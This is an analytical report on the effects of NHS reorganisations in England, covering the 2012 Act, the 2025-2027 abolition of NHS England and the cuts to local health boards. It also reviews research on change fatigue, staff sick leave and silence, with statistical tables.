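Supporters of the Act expected GPs with control of the money to treat more people outside hospital. Sheikh (2017) explained in *Evidence-based restructuring of health and social care* that this should have reduced both specialist appointments and hospital admissions. Critics feared the same reductions would happen because GPs would save money by refusing to refer patients who needed a specialist.

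Lopez Bernal, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Association between the 2012 Health and Social Care Act and specialist visits*, tested these predictions with hospital records up to December 2015. They estimated the trend before the reform, extended it forward to show what would have happened without a change, and measured how far the real figures departed from it. Leaving out the adjustment for seasons, their model was

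log(visits per 1,000 people) = *a* + *b* × (quarters since the start) + *c* × (quarters since the reform)

Here *b* is the original trend and *c* is the change in trend. A value of 0.011 for *c* means visits grew about 1.1% faster each quarter than before. Lopez Bernal and colleagues estimated *c* for England and for Scotland, then calculated the difference to allow for changes common to both countries. They left out the year from April 2012, when the commissioning groups were working alongside the old trusts.

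| Outcome | Change in England's trend, per quarter | Change relative to Scotland, per quarter (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| First visits to a specialist | +1.1% | +1.4% (0.6% to 2.1%) |
| First visits after a GP referral | +1.6% | +1.9% (1.1% to 2.7%) |
| All hospital admissions | −0.2% | 0.0% (−0.6% to 0.6%) |
| Planned admissions | −0.2% | −0.1% (−0.7% to 0.5%) |
| Emergency admissions | 0.0% | +0.2% (−0.5% to 1.0%) |

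Specialist visits rose, although almost everybody had expected them to fall. By the end of 2015 they were 12.7% above England's earlier trend, and there had been about 3.7 million extra visits since the reform. Lopez Bernal and colleagues suggested, without direct evidence, that GPs with more administrative work had less time for each patient and referred more of them to be safe. Changes in the number of GPs and specialists did not explain the increase.

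Lopez Bernal and colleagues had only two years of data to establish the trend in these visits, because a coding error forced them to discard outpatient records from before April 2010. GP referrals were flat in those two years. If that was a temporary lull, part of the later growth would have happened anyway, and the study would exaggerate the effect of the reform. The comparison with Scotland would not correct for this if the lull was only in England.

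A rise in visits could be good or bad for patient safety, because more people may have had a cancer diagnosed early or more may have queued for appointments they did not need. The results are evidence against the fear that GPs across the country would cut off access to specialists.

Emergency admissions are a better clue, because people whose illness is badly managed at home sometimes end up in hospital. The comparison with Scotland shows no clear change over the eleven quarters after the reform, but the interval runs from about 5% fewer emergency admissions to about 12% more, which is too wide to rule out a change. A hospital can also become more dangerous without admitting more patients, and a failure like Stafford's would not have been noticeable in a national total that had reached about 1.4 million emergency admissions a quarter.

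The National Audit Office had already found a similar gap in the official figures, which included little data on the quality of GP care, although GPs had taken on the most new work. It also found that hospital performance held up during the transition, except for waits in emergency departments. In 2015 the Health Foundation reviewed the wider evidence and praised the NHS for maintaining or improving quality "across a range of areas", in a passage quoted by the Milbank Memorial Fund. None of this evidence shows a general collapse in the safety of care after April 2013.

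### The King's Fund and the government

The King's Fund's *The NHS under the coalition government* (February 2015) concluded that the reorganisation had been distracting and damaging. The think tank thought claims of mass privatisation were exaggerated. It also credited the Act with some improvements, including closer involvement of GPs in commissioning, as the Health Estate Journal's *NHS reforms 'damaging and distracting'* reported. Its main objection was that ministers had chosen to reorganise the NHS just when it needed to concentrate on rising demand and a shortage of money. In *The coalition government's plans for the NHS in England*, the Fund's chief executive, Ham (2010), had called the plans far more ambitious and risky than the Labour reforms they built on.

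The King's Fund also worried that abolishing the strategic health authorities had left a "strategic vacuum", Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reported, with nobody to lead big changes to services. A region without such leadership might never carry out a reform like London's reorganisation of stroke care. But Greater Manchester centralised its stroke services in 2015, under the new system, so the Act had not made such changes impossible.

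Lansley left the health department in September 2012, seven months before his reforms took effect, and his successors had to defend them. In a July 2015 statement, available on Parallel Parliament, the government put administrative savings at £6.9 billion over five years, compared with an original forecast of £4.5 billion. The NHS had 18,000 fewer administrators, which the government said had helped to pay for 23,500 more clinical staff. The government also listed 3.4 million more outpatient appointments a year as a success, although one hope for the reform had been that fewer people would need them.

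This is a reasonable defence if the administrators were not doing much for patients. Extra doctors and nurses are a benefit, and Stafford had shown the harm that can result when a hospital has too few. But the government cited the National Audit Office in support of its claim that the savings far outweighed the costs, and left out the auditors' warning that the savings figures were probably too high. The starting point for the calculation seems to have included some spending unrelated to the reforms. We also can't tell from a headcount whether the people who left were surplus or knew which hospitals to worry about.

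### The shortage of money

The reorganisation coincided with the tightest budgets in the history of the NHS. According to *NHS finances under the Coalition* (2016), the service had to find £20 billion of efficiency savings in the four years to 2014/15, a target known as the Nicholson challenge after the NHS chief executive, David Nicholson. Darzi found that spending grew by about 1% a year in real terms until 2018, compared with a long-term average of 3.4%. After allowing for a larger and older population, it hardly grew at all.

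Four years of 1% annual growth rather than 3.4% leave a budget about 9% smaller than it would otherwise have been. NHS England received £95.6 billion in 2013–14, and for a budget of that size the shortfall is more than £9 billion in a single year. The reorganisation had a one-off cost of £1.4 billion. If waiting times got worse after 2013, the shortage of money is a more obvious explanation than the direct cost of the Act.

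The effects of the reorganisation and the cuts are also hard to separate, because ministers used the reorganisation to save money. The new bodies had administration budgets about a third smaller than those they replaced. When an immunisation team could not visit its GP practices, the reason may have been the larger area the Act had given it, a shortage of staff caused by the cuts, or both. A reorganisation with the old budget might have done much less damage, as might a cut of the same size that left the trusts in place, but England tried neither. Comparing England with Scotland removes the effect of austerity only to the extent that budgets were equally tight in both countries.

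### Darzi's judgement

Darzi wrote his report in nine weeks for the Labour government that took office in July 2024. He called the 2012 Act "a calamity without international precedent". He was not a neutral judge, having helped design the previous Labour government's health reforms. He argued that the government that passed the Act could have put GPs in charge by requiring them to hold a majority on the boards of the existing trusts, which he thought would have taken one sentence of legislation. Instead it abolished three tiers of management at the same time and left GPs to build new organisations from nothing.

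Darzi believed that the NHS had permanently lost capability as a result of the reorganisation. Experienced managers left, taking their skills, relationships and knowledge with them, and many managers told him that commissioning was weaker than it had been 15 years earlier. He considered this an important part of why the NHS was performing worse. But he listed it alongside austerity, the pandemic and the failure to listen to patients and staff, and he did not estimate how much each had contributed.

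His report also contains little evidence that the Act made treatment itself more dangerous. He thought most people received high-quality care once they were in the system and that some aspects of safety had improved, though he was worried about maternity units. The harm he described came mainly from waiting. He cited an estimate by the Royal College of Emergency Medicine that long waits in emergency departments were probably causing 14,000 extra deaths a year. Nobody has worked out how much shorter the waits would have been if the old management had stayed, so we cannot attribute any of these deaths to the Act.

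Darzi's criticism of constant reorganisation is easier to support. Ministers and officials spent years working around the Act before Parliament replaced much of it in 2022. Within a decade they had created and abolished five national bodies, including Health Education England, which had taken over the training of vaccinators in 2013. NHS England and the bodies it absorbed grew from 11,300 staff in 2013 to 19,500 in 2022, so the smaller administration that Lansley's successors had celebrated did not last at national level. Darzi found that managers routinely disagreed about how the system made decisions. The chair of one hospital group told him that almost every senior manager was "living in their own reality of how the system works".

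He concluded that the new regional and local structure was basically sound and needed clearer roles. He called another top-down reorganisation of NHS England and the integrated care boards "neither necessary nor desirable". Six months later, the government announced that it would abolish NHS England.

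## The abolition of NHS England and the cuts to local health boards, 2025 to 2027

The prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced the abolition of NHS England on 13 March 2025, in a speech billed as being about AI in the public sector. A few weeks earlier, his health secretary, Wes Streeting, had said he would not abolish it. He thought this could take a great deal of time and money and "not make a single difference to the patient interest" (Hoddinott, 2026, *One year on*). In March, ministers also told the integrated care boards, which commission care locally, to halve their running costs.

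### How the plan developed

According to Civil Service World, Starmer saw no justification for "two layers of bureaucracy", or for letting an arm's-length body rather than the department decide how to spend £200 billion. The department then had about 3,500 core staff and NHS England about 15,000. Former senior officials told PoliticsHome that the department sometimes struggled to get data from NHS England. Other parties in Parliament also supported the plan.

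Streeting (2025) gave MPs the details that November in *Transforming our health service*. The government would abolish NHS England by March 2027. By March 2028 it would cut up to half of the staff at NHS England, the department and the boards, removing about 18,000 posts. Streeting expected to save more than £1 billion a year by the end of the Parliament. He also blamed the 2012 reorganisation for "worse care for patients at soaring costs". If he was right, there was reason to worry that another large reorganisation might also harm care.

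In January 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care told its staff that the merged organisation would start operating in April 2027 (Dunton, 2026, *DHSC details timeline for completion of NHS England ‘merger’*). MPs on the Health and Social Care Committee asked to examine a draft of the legislation in advance, but the department refused in March because of the deadline (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026). Ministers introduced the Health Bill on 14 May (Parallel Parliament, 2026, *Health Bill 2026-27*).

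By 27 May James Murray had replaced Streeting as health secretary, and Murray (2026) wrote to NHS staff that he was excited to continue Streeting's work. By September Andy Burnham was prime minister and Yvette Cooper was health secretary, and the Institute for Government had published *Will Yvette Cooper and Andy Burnham still abolish NHS England?* (2026). They went ahead with the plan, and the Bill went to the House of Lords that autumn.

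About five months before the new department was due to start work, Cooper then announced a special health authority to take on thousands of NHS England's employees, according to Head Topics' *Yvette Cooper Creates New Quango to Replace NHS England*. She did this because some NHS executives earn up to £45,000 more than civil servants in equivalent jobs, and the Treasury would have had to approve each of the higher salaries separately if they had joined the department.

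Cooper still intended to abolish NHS England and move its duties into the department by April 2027. This was close to the official date of March 2027 that Streeting had given, though Head Topics called it a delay from October 2026. It was unclear whether the planned cuts of about 9,000 jobs at NHS England would go ahead. The Conservative health spokesman, Damian Hinds, accused the government of setting up one quango to close another.

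The new authority is meant to be temporary, so some staff may change employer twice. Each move is another chance to lose track of unfinished safety work.

### What the auditors found at the local boards

The National Audit Office examined the cuts to the boards in a report published on 4 November 2026. England had 42 boards in spring 2025 and 25 boards or clusters by April 2026. Boards in a cluster work together without formally merging. Ministers had originally wanted to halve the boards' running costs of about £2 billion a year, but the final instruction was to cut them by 43%. NHS England estimated that this meant losing about 8,000 full-time posts, or a third of the boards' staff.

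These figures imply that the boards had about 24,000 staff, or 570 each. After the cuts, each of the 25 boards or clusters would have about 640 staff but serve a population two thirds larger on average, so each employee would cover about 50% more people. Some of the cuts may be harmless, because a merged board needs only one finance department. The 2006 mergers stretched the West Midlands regional authority even further.

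The cuts are also uneven, because they depend on what each board spent before. Smyth (2026) explained in *Integrated Care Boards* that NHS England had capped running costs at £19 per head, after adjusting the population for its health needs. A board that used to spend £38 a head has to cut by half, while one that spent £25 has to cut by about a quarter. A board that spent more because it was watching a troubled hospital closely would get no allowance for that.

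The full saving would be £908 million a year, about two days' worth of the £171 billion the boards are responsible for. The National Audit Office reported in its press release *DHSC and NHSE must protect ICB capacity and capability* that running costs in 2026–27 would probably be £200 million above target. The boards spent £582 million on redundancies in 2025–26. On these figures the cuts should pay for themselves within a year of taking effect, provided the savings last and the NHS does not rehire the people it has paid to leave. It rehired many such people after 2012, and the auditors warned against doing so again.

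The auditors' main criticism was that boards had to decide which staff to keep before their future role and their relationships with councils and NHS England's regional teams were settled. The department and NHS England closely monitored the boards' savings, but had less assurance that the boards would keep the skills they needed to plan and buy care.

In May 2025 the government put services for children with special educational needs and disabilities on a list of work that it might take away from the boards. Ten months later, Hoddinott wrote, it still had not decided, and some boards had already made the staff redundant. The MJ, a local government magazine, reported that he later told MPs some boards had cut the entire function because they believed it was leaving their remit. The department replied that it had set clear expectations that boards must carry out their legal duties to these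 children.

This is unusually direct evidence of unclear responsibility. The boards still had the duty, and the department thought it had made this clear, but some boards no longer had anyone to do the work. The evidence doesn't show what happened to the children, since schools and councils also support them and might have filled the gap.

Councils also told the auditors that the loss of experienced people had disrupted programmes and weakened joint commissioning, in which a council and a board plan and pay for services together (Healthcare Today, *Experienced and skilled staff must be protected amid Integrated Care Board cuts*, 2026). Some boards also expected to spend less on preventing illness and on neighbourhood health services, which were supposed to be the purpose of the reforms. Hoddinott argued that working relationships between agencies take years to build and that the restructuring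 had destroyed them. He also credited the government with improving its planning of the national merger.

The National Audit Office also found some benefits. Boards had acted quickly, and most had worked out a new way of operating. Those that had merged or joined a cluster reported advantages, and some of the newly formed boards were already making progress on plans for local health. The auditors thought that working more closely with councils could eventually improve prevention and care outside hospital.

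The auditors examined the instructions that the boards received and how the department and NHS England checked on the boards. Their report does not cover the merger of NHS England into the department. Because they do not audit the boards themselves, they did not judge any board's plans or compare the boards' progress, and they would not necessarily have noticed a board that was about to lose oversight of a dangerous hospital.

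### Morale at the boards

The auditors found that the restructuring had affected morale. Morale fell at all 19 boards that answered the 2025 NHS staff survey, according to Hoddinott. HSJ's *ICB morale plummets amid restructures* reported that many other boards did not take part. Those boards may have been in a worse state. Board leaders interviewed by the Health Foundation described colleagues as "on their knees", according to an HSJ story summarised by the charity Patient Safety Learning (2026).

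Part of the strain came from waiting. Ministers announced the cuts in March 2025 but did not confirm the money for voluntary redundancies until November, so for eight months staff knew that many of them would lose their jobs but not when or on what terms.

The effects of restructuring are hard to separate from those of the wider shortage of money. In a survey by the NHS Alliance, which represents NHS organisations, 93% of leaders of boards and hospital trusts said that having to make savings had worsened morale. Most hospital trusts were not being reorganised, so the savings alone may have worsened morale there.

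### The boundaries may change again

The new arrangement may not last. In July 2026 the government promised that by the end of the Parliament it would align the boards' boundaries with those of strategic authorities, the regional bodies to which it is devolving power. Most boards and clusters do not fit these boundaries. In November, Weightmans reported that formal mergers planned for April 2027 would not go ahead, to allow time to decide how the NHS and local government should fit together.

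Postponing the mergers makes sense if the government would have had to undo them, but it leaves the boards in temporary clusters that will be redrawn again. Turner estimates that reorganised bodies take at least two years to settle, so clusters formed by April 2026 would settle in spring 2028 at the earliest. By then they could be preparing for the next change. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, had already expressed "diminishing confidence" that the boards could do their job.

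### What the Patient Safety Commissioner and the nurses told MPs

Less than two weeks after Starmer's speech, MPs asked the Patient Safety Commissioner, Henrietta Hughes, whether reorganisation could put patients at risk. "Absolutely," she replied. Hughes, a GP, had worked in a primary care trust during the previous major reorganisation. In the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) she described a constant risk of "a loss of organisational memory and people being quite distracted".

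She had already asked NHS England's leaders how they would hand over their work. Her small office had several safety projects open with NHS England, including work on valproate, an epilepsy drug that can harm unborn babies, and on surgical mesh, which has injured many women. She planned to find out which team would take over each project. The officials who merged the West Midlands health authorities in 2006 had done much less.

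At the same hearing, Sharon Brennan of National Voices, a coalition of health charities, gave an early example of distraction. The mental health charity Mind had told her that everyone at one board had been warned of redundancy and that people there were not answering emails. She expected this to settle down. She had also heard of recruitment freezes in the networks that help stroke patients get rehabilitation. She said the boards already had to make a 30% cut before the new one, and NHS England had been through another reorganisation only two years earlier.

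Nicola Ranger, who leads the nurses' union, the Royal College of Nursing, objected to the idea that the cuts would affect only bureaucrats. Nearly 4,000 of the union's members worked at NHS England and the boards, in jobs such as infection control and protecting vulnerable patients. She feared that halving the boards' costs could harm patients, but she understood why ministers wanted to take direct responsibility for a service in crisis.

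Ranger did not expect the national merger to affect most nurses on the wards. She was more worried that hospitals, which had to save money at the same time, might cut nursing posts. She reminded the committee that Stafford had been short of nurses. Phil Banfield of the British Medical Association also doubted that cutting the national bodies would make any immediate difference to wards and clinics. Their view is plausible, but Hughes was worried about unfinished safety projects, and ward staff might not notice for a long time that one had stopped.

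The RCN later found that the original text of the Health Bill left out an existing rule that every foundation trust must have a registered nurse or midwife as an executive director. The union called this "a brazen attack on patient safety", and ministers restored the rule in June 2026. Nobody seems to have campaigned to remove it. When a government rewrites this much health law at once, a safeguard can be lost unless somebody notices that it is missing.

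### The safety investigators and the patients' watchdog

The Bill also proposed to abolish the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which became independent only in 2023, and give its work to the Care Quality Commission (CQC). Like an air accident investigator, HSSIB looks for the causes of harm across the whole health service without assigning blame. HSSIB explains that people who talk to it have a "safe space", meaning that it must not share their evidence with outsiders and that regulators and courts cannot use that evidence.

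The proposal to move the safety investigators into the Care Quality Commission (CQC) came from Penny Dash's review of patient safety, which the government published in July 2025. She found that too many organisations had overlapping roles and that investigators produced large numbers of recommendations without making care much better. In its fact sheet *Health Bill* (May 2026), the Department of Health and Social Care argued that hospitals would pay more attention to recommendations from their own regulator and that the CQC would learn from the investigators. The investigators would work in a separate unit with the same legal protections, and the transfer would wait until the CQC, which was recovering from serious problems, had improved.

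Morecambe Bay, where the supervising bodies relied on one another's checks, gives this argument some support. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 59* (2026) records that Karin Smyth, the health minister, told MPs in July 2026 that patients and others could give feedback through more than 70 channels or organisations. But abolishing HSSIB would have reduced that number by one at most.

The main objection was that staff would be less willing to talk. A nurse who has made a mistake might not trust a promise of confidentiality from an organisation that can also prosecute her hospital, even if the promise is legally sound. The RCN and the Royal College of Emergency Medicine raised this concern. Healthcare Management's *Health Bill risks 'patient safety bonfire', Lib Dems claim* reported that the CQC itself had warned of a conflict of interest.

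HSSIB's chief executive also said that her investigators would find it very hard to comment on how the CQC did its job once they were part of it. This matters because regulators sometimes contribute to a disaster. Kirkup could criticise the CQC freely over Morecambe Bay because he did not work for it. Caroline Johnson, a paediatrician who spoke for the Conservatives in the debate, said that the government expected the health secretary to choose the subject of most investigations, a power ministers had seldom used.

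Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) reported that ministers dropped the transfer plan in October 2026. The Department of Health and Social Care confirmed that HSSIB would keep its current legal status. By then the investigators had spent 15 months under threat of a move, and any time they had spent preparing for it was lost.

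Cooper also kept Healthwatch England, which collects patients' experiences of the NHS with the help of about 150 local branches. The Bill would have given its work to the boards and to councils. The Local Government Association warned that this could leave NHS bodies in effect assessing themselves, according to UA.News' *Minister Cooper retains Healthwatch England*, summarising a Guardian story. The boards would also have taken on this work while losing a third of their staff.

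These reversals show that Parliament, unions and charities can remove some of the risks from a reorganisation while it is under way. They had less influence over the cuts to the boards, most of which went ahead before the Bill became law.

### Whether the changes have harmed patients

None of the auditors, witnesses or campaigners cited here identified a patient harmed by this reorganisation. Most were predicting what might happen. Some described disruption that had already occurred, which is stronger evidence, but disruption does not always affect patients. The table lists the main concerns and what an investigator would need to find.

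| Concern | Evidence so far | What would show harm |
|---|---|---|
| Boards no longer do work that is still their duty | Some boards cut their special needs staff (Hoddinott) | Children who waited longer for help, or lost it, at those boards but not at others |
| Experienced staff leave | Councils report disrupted programmes (Healthcare Today) | A known danger that the new staff never heard about |
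| Safety projects stall | Hughes's warning; no stalled project named | Injuries from a drug or device after a planned safeguard was delayed |
| Exhausted staff stop raising problems | Lower morale in surveys | Fewer warnings from boards where morale fell most |

Smyth told NHS leaders in November 2026 that waiting lists were more than 200,000 lower than two years earlier. This is evidence against a general collapse, although the lists might have fallen further without the reorganisation. Like other national totals, they would not reveal that a particular unit was dangerous.

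In December 2025, a minister said that "no formal assessment has been made" of how the reorganisation affected the satisfaction of the local health boards' staff, though she acknowledged that the changes directly affected them (Merron, 2025, *Integrated Care Boards*). Critics of the changes sometimes cite this answer, but she was not asked about patients. In May 2026, the Department of Health and Social Care published an assessment of the costs and benefits of abolishing NHS England, 14 months after Starmer had announced the decision.

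The National Audit Office also warned that the government was still working out how to judge the new boards' performance, which may make it hard to track the effect on people's health. By 2028 the department should know how much money the boards have saved. To find out whether the cuts harmed patients, somebody would have to compare the boards that cut most with those that cut least, using records from before the staff left as a baseline.

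## Change fatigue: how it is measured and what it predicts

Low morale, like that at the local health boards in 2025, can come from pay or workload as well as from reorganisation. Change fatigue is more specifically the exhaustion and passivity that follow too much imposed change. If it makes staff worse at looking after patients or less willing to report danger, a series of reorganisations could do harm even when each one is well planned. There is reasonable evidence that reorganisation makes some staff ill and some evidence that repeated reform makes them keep quiet, but much weaker evidence that patients are harmed.

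### How it differs from resistance and burnout

Cao, Lin and colleagues read 29 papers to work out what researchers mean by change fatigue, and identified four features: constant change, exhaustion, a reduced sense of agency, and passive acceptance (*A Concept Analysis of Change Fatigue Among Nurses*, 2024).

Change fatigue differs from resistance in that it is passive. Somebody who resists a reorganisation argues against it or refuses to cooperate, while somebody with change fatigue may dislike it just as much but does what is required and says nothing. In a hospital, this could be more dangerous than resistance. If a nurse objects that nobody will be reading incident reports after a merger, her managers learn about the problem, but if she says nothing, they could easily mistake her silence for agreement.

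Burnout is harder to separate from change fatigue. It can come from long shifts or distressing work on a ward that has not changed for years, whereas change fatigue is supposed to come from organisational change. But the nursing researcher Kim McMillan, whose definition Cao and colleagues quote, includes burnout among the feelings that make up change fatigue. The two therefore differ more in cause than in how the person feels, so a researcher has to find out why a nurse is exhausted to tell them apart.

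Cao and colleagues invented a nurse, Mrs X, as a typical case. During the pandemic her department makes her track the movements of patients' relatives twice a day, and a new risk scale requires her to assess every patient twice on admission. She becomes exhausted and starts to doubt that the changes are worthwhile. Another invented nurse, Mrs Z, goes through many changes and feels fine, because her unit has prepared for them and has experienced staff to help. Mrs X's managers have given her more work, but they have not reorganised her hospital. Research on change fatigue covers new procedures and new technology as well as reorganisation, so its findings may not apply equally to all of them.

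### The six-item questionnaire

Most researchers measure change fatigue with a questionnaire that Bernerth, Walker and Harris published in 2011. They wanted to study how multiple changes affected employees' well-being, commitment and intention to leave, according to *Identifying Change Fatigue in Nurses From Southwestern China via Latent Profile Analysis*. People rate six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so total scores range from 6 to 42, with a midpoint of 24.

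*Analysis of the potential profile and influencing factors of nurses' change fatigue* prints all six statements. Two are "I'm tired of all the changes in the organization" and "The organization has introduced too many change measures." Three more say that the number of changes is overwhelming, that staff have to change too many things, and that somebody always seems to be asking for another change. The last says that the respondent would like a period of stability before any more changes.

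Only one of these statements is directly about being tired. Most are about whether there is too much change, and none is about whether the person has become passive. An employee who was organising a protest against a merger could score 42. *The Mediating Role of Organizational Silence* reports a reliability of 0.92 out of 1, but this shows only that people who agree with one statement usually agree with the rest.

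It is also unclear what counts as a high score. The 725 nurses in *Latent profile analysis of change fatigue* averaged 24.33, almost exactly the total for choosing the middle answer to every statement. The study that prints the six statements put 40% of its 650 nurses in a low group, 41% in a moderate group and 19% in a high group, but these labels only rank the groups against one another. Nurses in the high group were more fatigued than the others, but not necessarily fatigued enough to make mistakes. *Determining the Relationship Between Change Fatigue and Innovation Climate Among Nurses*, by researchers in Istanbul, used a five-point version and reported the average answer rather than the total, so its scores need converting before they can be compared with those from the other studies.

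### Sick leave after hospital mergers in Norway

The best evidence on staff health comes from official records. *The effect of hospital mergers on long-term sickness absence among hospital employees* followed 107,209 people at 57 Norwegian hospitals, which went through 23 mergers between 2000 and 2009. It tracked absences of more than 16 days, which required a doctor's certificate. The records of these absences were complete because the state took over sick pay on day 17.

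The researchers compared each employee's odds of a long absence in the years around a merger with the same person's odds in other years. (The odds are the chance of having a long absence divided by the chance of not having one.) Comparing people with themselves removes the effect of lasting differences between employees, such as chronic illness, and between hospitals. They also allowed for the general rise in absence and for stricter sick-pay rules introduced in 2004.

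| Time | All staff | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year as separate hospitals | Odds up 5% | Up 4% | No clear change |
| First year after merging | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Second year | Up 4% | Up 5% | No clear change |
| Third year | Up 7% | Up 8% | No clear change |
| Fourth year | Up 9% | Up 8% | Up 17% |
| Fifth year | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

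These effects are small. About 28.2% of women would have a long absence in an ordinary year, and this rose to 29.8% in the fourth year after a merger, or 16 more women in every thousand. Women who took long sick leave missed an average of 98 days a year. If the extra absences were of average length, a hospital with a thousand female employees lost the equivalent of about four people for the year.

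The timing suggests that people may first have worried about the merger itself, settled down, and then struggled when managers began to combine departments two or three years later. The researchers favour this explanation, but they had no record of what happened inside each hospital. Some hospitals had also started a second merger within six years of the first, which could account for part of the later rise. Fear of redundancy is a less likely explanation, because layoffs were rare and the number of hospital staff grew.

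The smaller number of men may explain why there was no clear effect on them in most years. About a fifth of the employees were men, and they took less long-term sick leave. They were also much more likely to be doctors, who may respond to a merger differently from nurses.

Earlier studies had mixed results. The Norwegian researchers cite a study of 24,036 Swedish employees that found no effect of mergers on absences of 90 days or more, and a Danish study that found no increase in depression after local authorities merged. Both may have missed an effect, because the Swedish researchers measured absence up to nine years after the merger and the Danish staff knew about theirs before the first measurements. In merged NHS trusts, however, nurses whose jobs were affected reported more stress and job pressure than nurses whose jobs were not.

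None of this measures change fatigue directly. A doctor's certificate records that somebody was ill, but the illness could have come from uncertainty, extra work or conflict with new colleagues. Sick leave records also omit people who go to work ill, which may be worse for patients than staying at home.

### Several changes at once in Danish hospitals

Jensen, Flachs and colleagues (2018), in *Dual impact of organisational change on subsequent exit from work unit*, studied smaller units. They asked managers in the public health service of the Copenhagen region whether their ward or office had merged, split, moved, changed management, laid people off or lost part of its budget in the second half of 2013. They then used payroll records to see which of 14,388 employees left the unit or took long-term sick leave in 2014. This is a good design because the data on the changes and the data on what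 happened to staff came from separate sources.

| Types of change in late 2013 | Left the unit in 2014 | Rate of leaving, compared with no change (95% confidence interval) | Odds of sick leave of 29 days or more, compared with no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One | 17.1% | 1.04 (0.95 to 1.15) | 1.13 (0.96 to 1.33) |
| Two | 17.5% | 1.04 (0.90 to 1.20) | 1.23 (0.96 to 1.58) |
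| Three or more | 22.9% | 1.52 (1.30 to 1.79) | 1.13 (0.81 to 1.56) |

One or two changes made little difference to how many people left. With three or more, about six extra people left for every hundred employees, or roughly one more from a team of 16. Losing even one person could damage organisational memory, depending on who leaves.

The odds of long-term sick leave were about 15% higher after any change, but they did not keep rising with the number of changes. Jensen and colleagues concluded that the type of change mattered more than the number. Layoffs, for example, had no clear effect on how many of the remaining staff left, but raised their odds of long-term sick leave by 31%.

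The count of changes also does not distinguish one large reorganisation from several small ones. Among employees who experienced three or more changes, 74% had been through a merger and 72% had new management. In many cases, the three changes may have been one large merger that brought a new manager and a new building. The study may therefore show that large reorganisations cause people to leave, rather than that many small ones do.

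Managers may have intended some of the departures, since they sometimes split a unit partly to get rid of people. They received the questionnaire more than two years after the changes, and 41% did not reply. Staff in units without a reply were somewhat more likely to leave, so Jensen and colleagues thought they had probably underestimated the effect. They also excluded units in which fewer than 30% of the staff stayed together, where reorganisation may have done the most damage.

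### Repeated reform and staff who keep quiet

The Norwegian and Danish studies mostly measure what follows a single reorganisation or a cluster of changes. Wynen, Verhoest and Kleizen (2019), in *Are public organizations suffering from repetitive change injury?*, studied the whole sequence by comparing public organisations' absence rates over time with their histories of mergers, splits, new tasks and changes in legal status. They borrowed the idea of repetitive strain injury, in which movements that are harmless once become harmful through repetition. Intense sequences of reform raised absence "disproportionally", and Wynen and colleagues suggested that organisations remember reforms for longer than people often assume.

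This study comes closest to showing that repeated restructuring is worse than occasional restructuring. It followed organisations over time, which makes its result more convincing than one from a single survey. But if governments mostly restructured organisations that were already failing, absence might have risen anyway.

Staff silence may matter more for patient safety than sick leave does. *Defensive silence* means withholding an idea or concern for fear of conflict. *Just keep silent… Defensive silence as a reaction to successive structural reforms* (2020) combined Norwegian staff surveys with a database of reforms and found that repeated reform affected how much employees kept quiet in this way. The number of reforms came from the database, so unhappy employees could not exaggerate it. But employees reported their own silence, and the surveys were not about reporting dangerous care.

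Kleizen's *Legacies of the past* (2020) brought this research together. It also found that perceived autonomy was lower in repeatedly reformed organisations, and that their staff paid more attention to signals from politicians. Kleizen thought this could affect bodies that are supposed to be independent, including supervisory agencies. Inspectors in England, who saw two hospital regulators abolished in five years, might well have become more wary of embarrassing a minister. But Kleizen did not test whether reformed regulators miss dangerous hospitals more often.

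### Nurses who rate their own care

In *Perceived Organizational Support and Nurses' Pressure Injury Care Behaviors* (October 2026), Zhang, Liu and Dong look more directly at patient care. They surveyed 524 nurses at three large hospitals in Xinjiang, in western China. Pressure injuries, or bedsores, develop when a patient lies in one position for too long. Nurses can prevent most of them by regularly turning patients and checking their skin. The nurses rated their own preventive care on a scale from 14 to 70. They also rated their change fatigue, how well the hospital supported them and how confident they were about managing bedsores.

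Nurses with more change fatigue reported worse care. The standardised coefficient, written β, was −0.187. It compares two nurses who feel equally well supported and equally confident, but whose change fatigue differs by one standard deviation, a measure of how much scores typically vary. The more fatigued nurse's care score is expected to be 0.187 standard deviations lower. In the original units,

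10.26 points more fatigue × (−0.176) = about 1.8 points less on the care scale.

This is a small difference on a scale with a range of 56 points. After allowing for support and confidence, change fatigue by itself explains about 2.6% of the variation in care scores (β² divided by 1.35, to correct for the overlap between fatigue and the other two ratings). Also allowing for the nurses' experience and hospital reduced β to −0.163, which brings the share explained below 2%.

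The raw correlation between fatigue and care was much stronger, at −0.646, which corresponds to about 42% of the variation rather than 2.6%. The two percentages differ because fatigued nurses also felt less supported and less confident. The 2.6% would understate the effect of change fatigue if fatigue had lowered their confidence, while the 42% would greatly overstate it if a badly run hospital had caused all three problems.

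Zhang and colleagues proposed that support builds confidence, which reduces fatigue, which improves care. Their model had as many adjustable values as facts to explain, so it was bound to fit the data perfectly, and a model in which fatigue reduces confidence would have fitted just as well. The full chain accounts for only about 4% of the total association between support and care. They acknowledged that a single survey could not establish the order of these steps.

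Another concern is that each nurse supplied all the answers, and someone in a bad mood may give low marks to her employer, her own abilities and her work. Based on the published coefficients, the three other ratings together explain about 75% of the variation in how nurses rated their care, which is suspiciously high for something as complicated as nursing. The 13 answers about support were so similar that Zhang and colleagues advised caution. They ran two statistical checks for this kind of bias and found no serious problem, but such checks cannot replace direct observation of care, such as how often nurses turn their patients.

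Nurses at one hospital averaged 33 for change fatigue, compared with 25 and 23 at the other two, and 48 for care, compared with 61 and 63. This gap in care is about seven times the difference associated with one standard deviation of fatigue. The hospital may have had too many changes, too few nurses or poor managers, but three hospitals are too few to tell.

### Workload as another explanation

Zhang and colleagues did not measure workload, and a heavy workload could produce the same pattern. A nurse with too many patients will skip some skin checks, as rushed nurses at Maidstone skipped hand-washing, and will probably also resent a new form. In the survey of 725 nurses, nearly three quarters said their workload was heavier than normal.

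But change may also do harm by increasing workload. Cao and colleagues list workload among the causes of change fatigue, and describe a study from the pandemic in which changes multiplied and over a third of nurses worked more than ten extra hours a week. If a reorganisation creates the extra work, adjusting for workload will remove part of the reorganisation's harm from the estimate. Researchers who don't adjust, though, will attribute the effects of a staff shortage to the reorganisation if the ward was already short of staff. To separate the two, they would need to know the staffing on each ward before the change.

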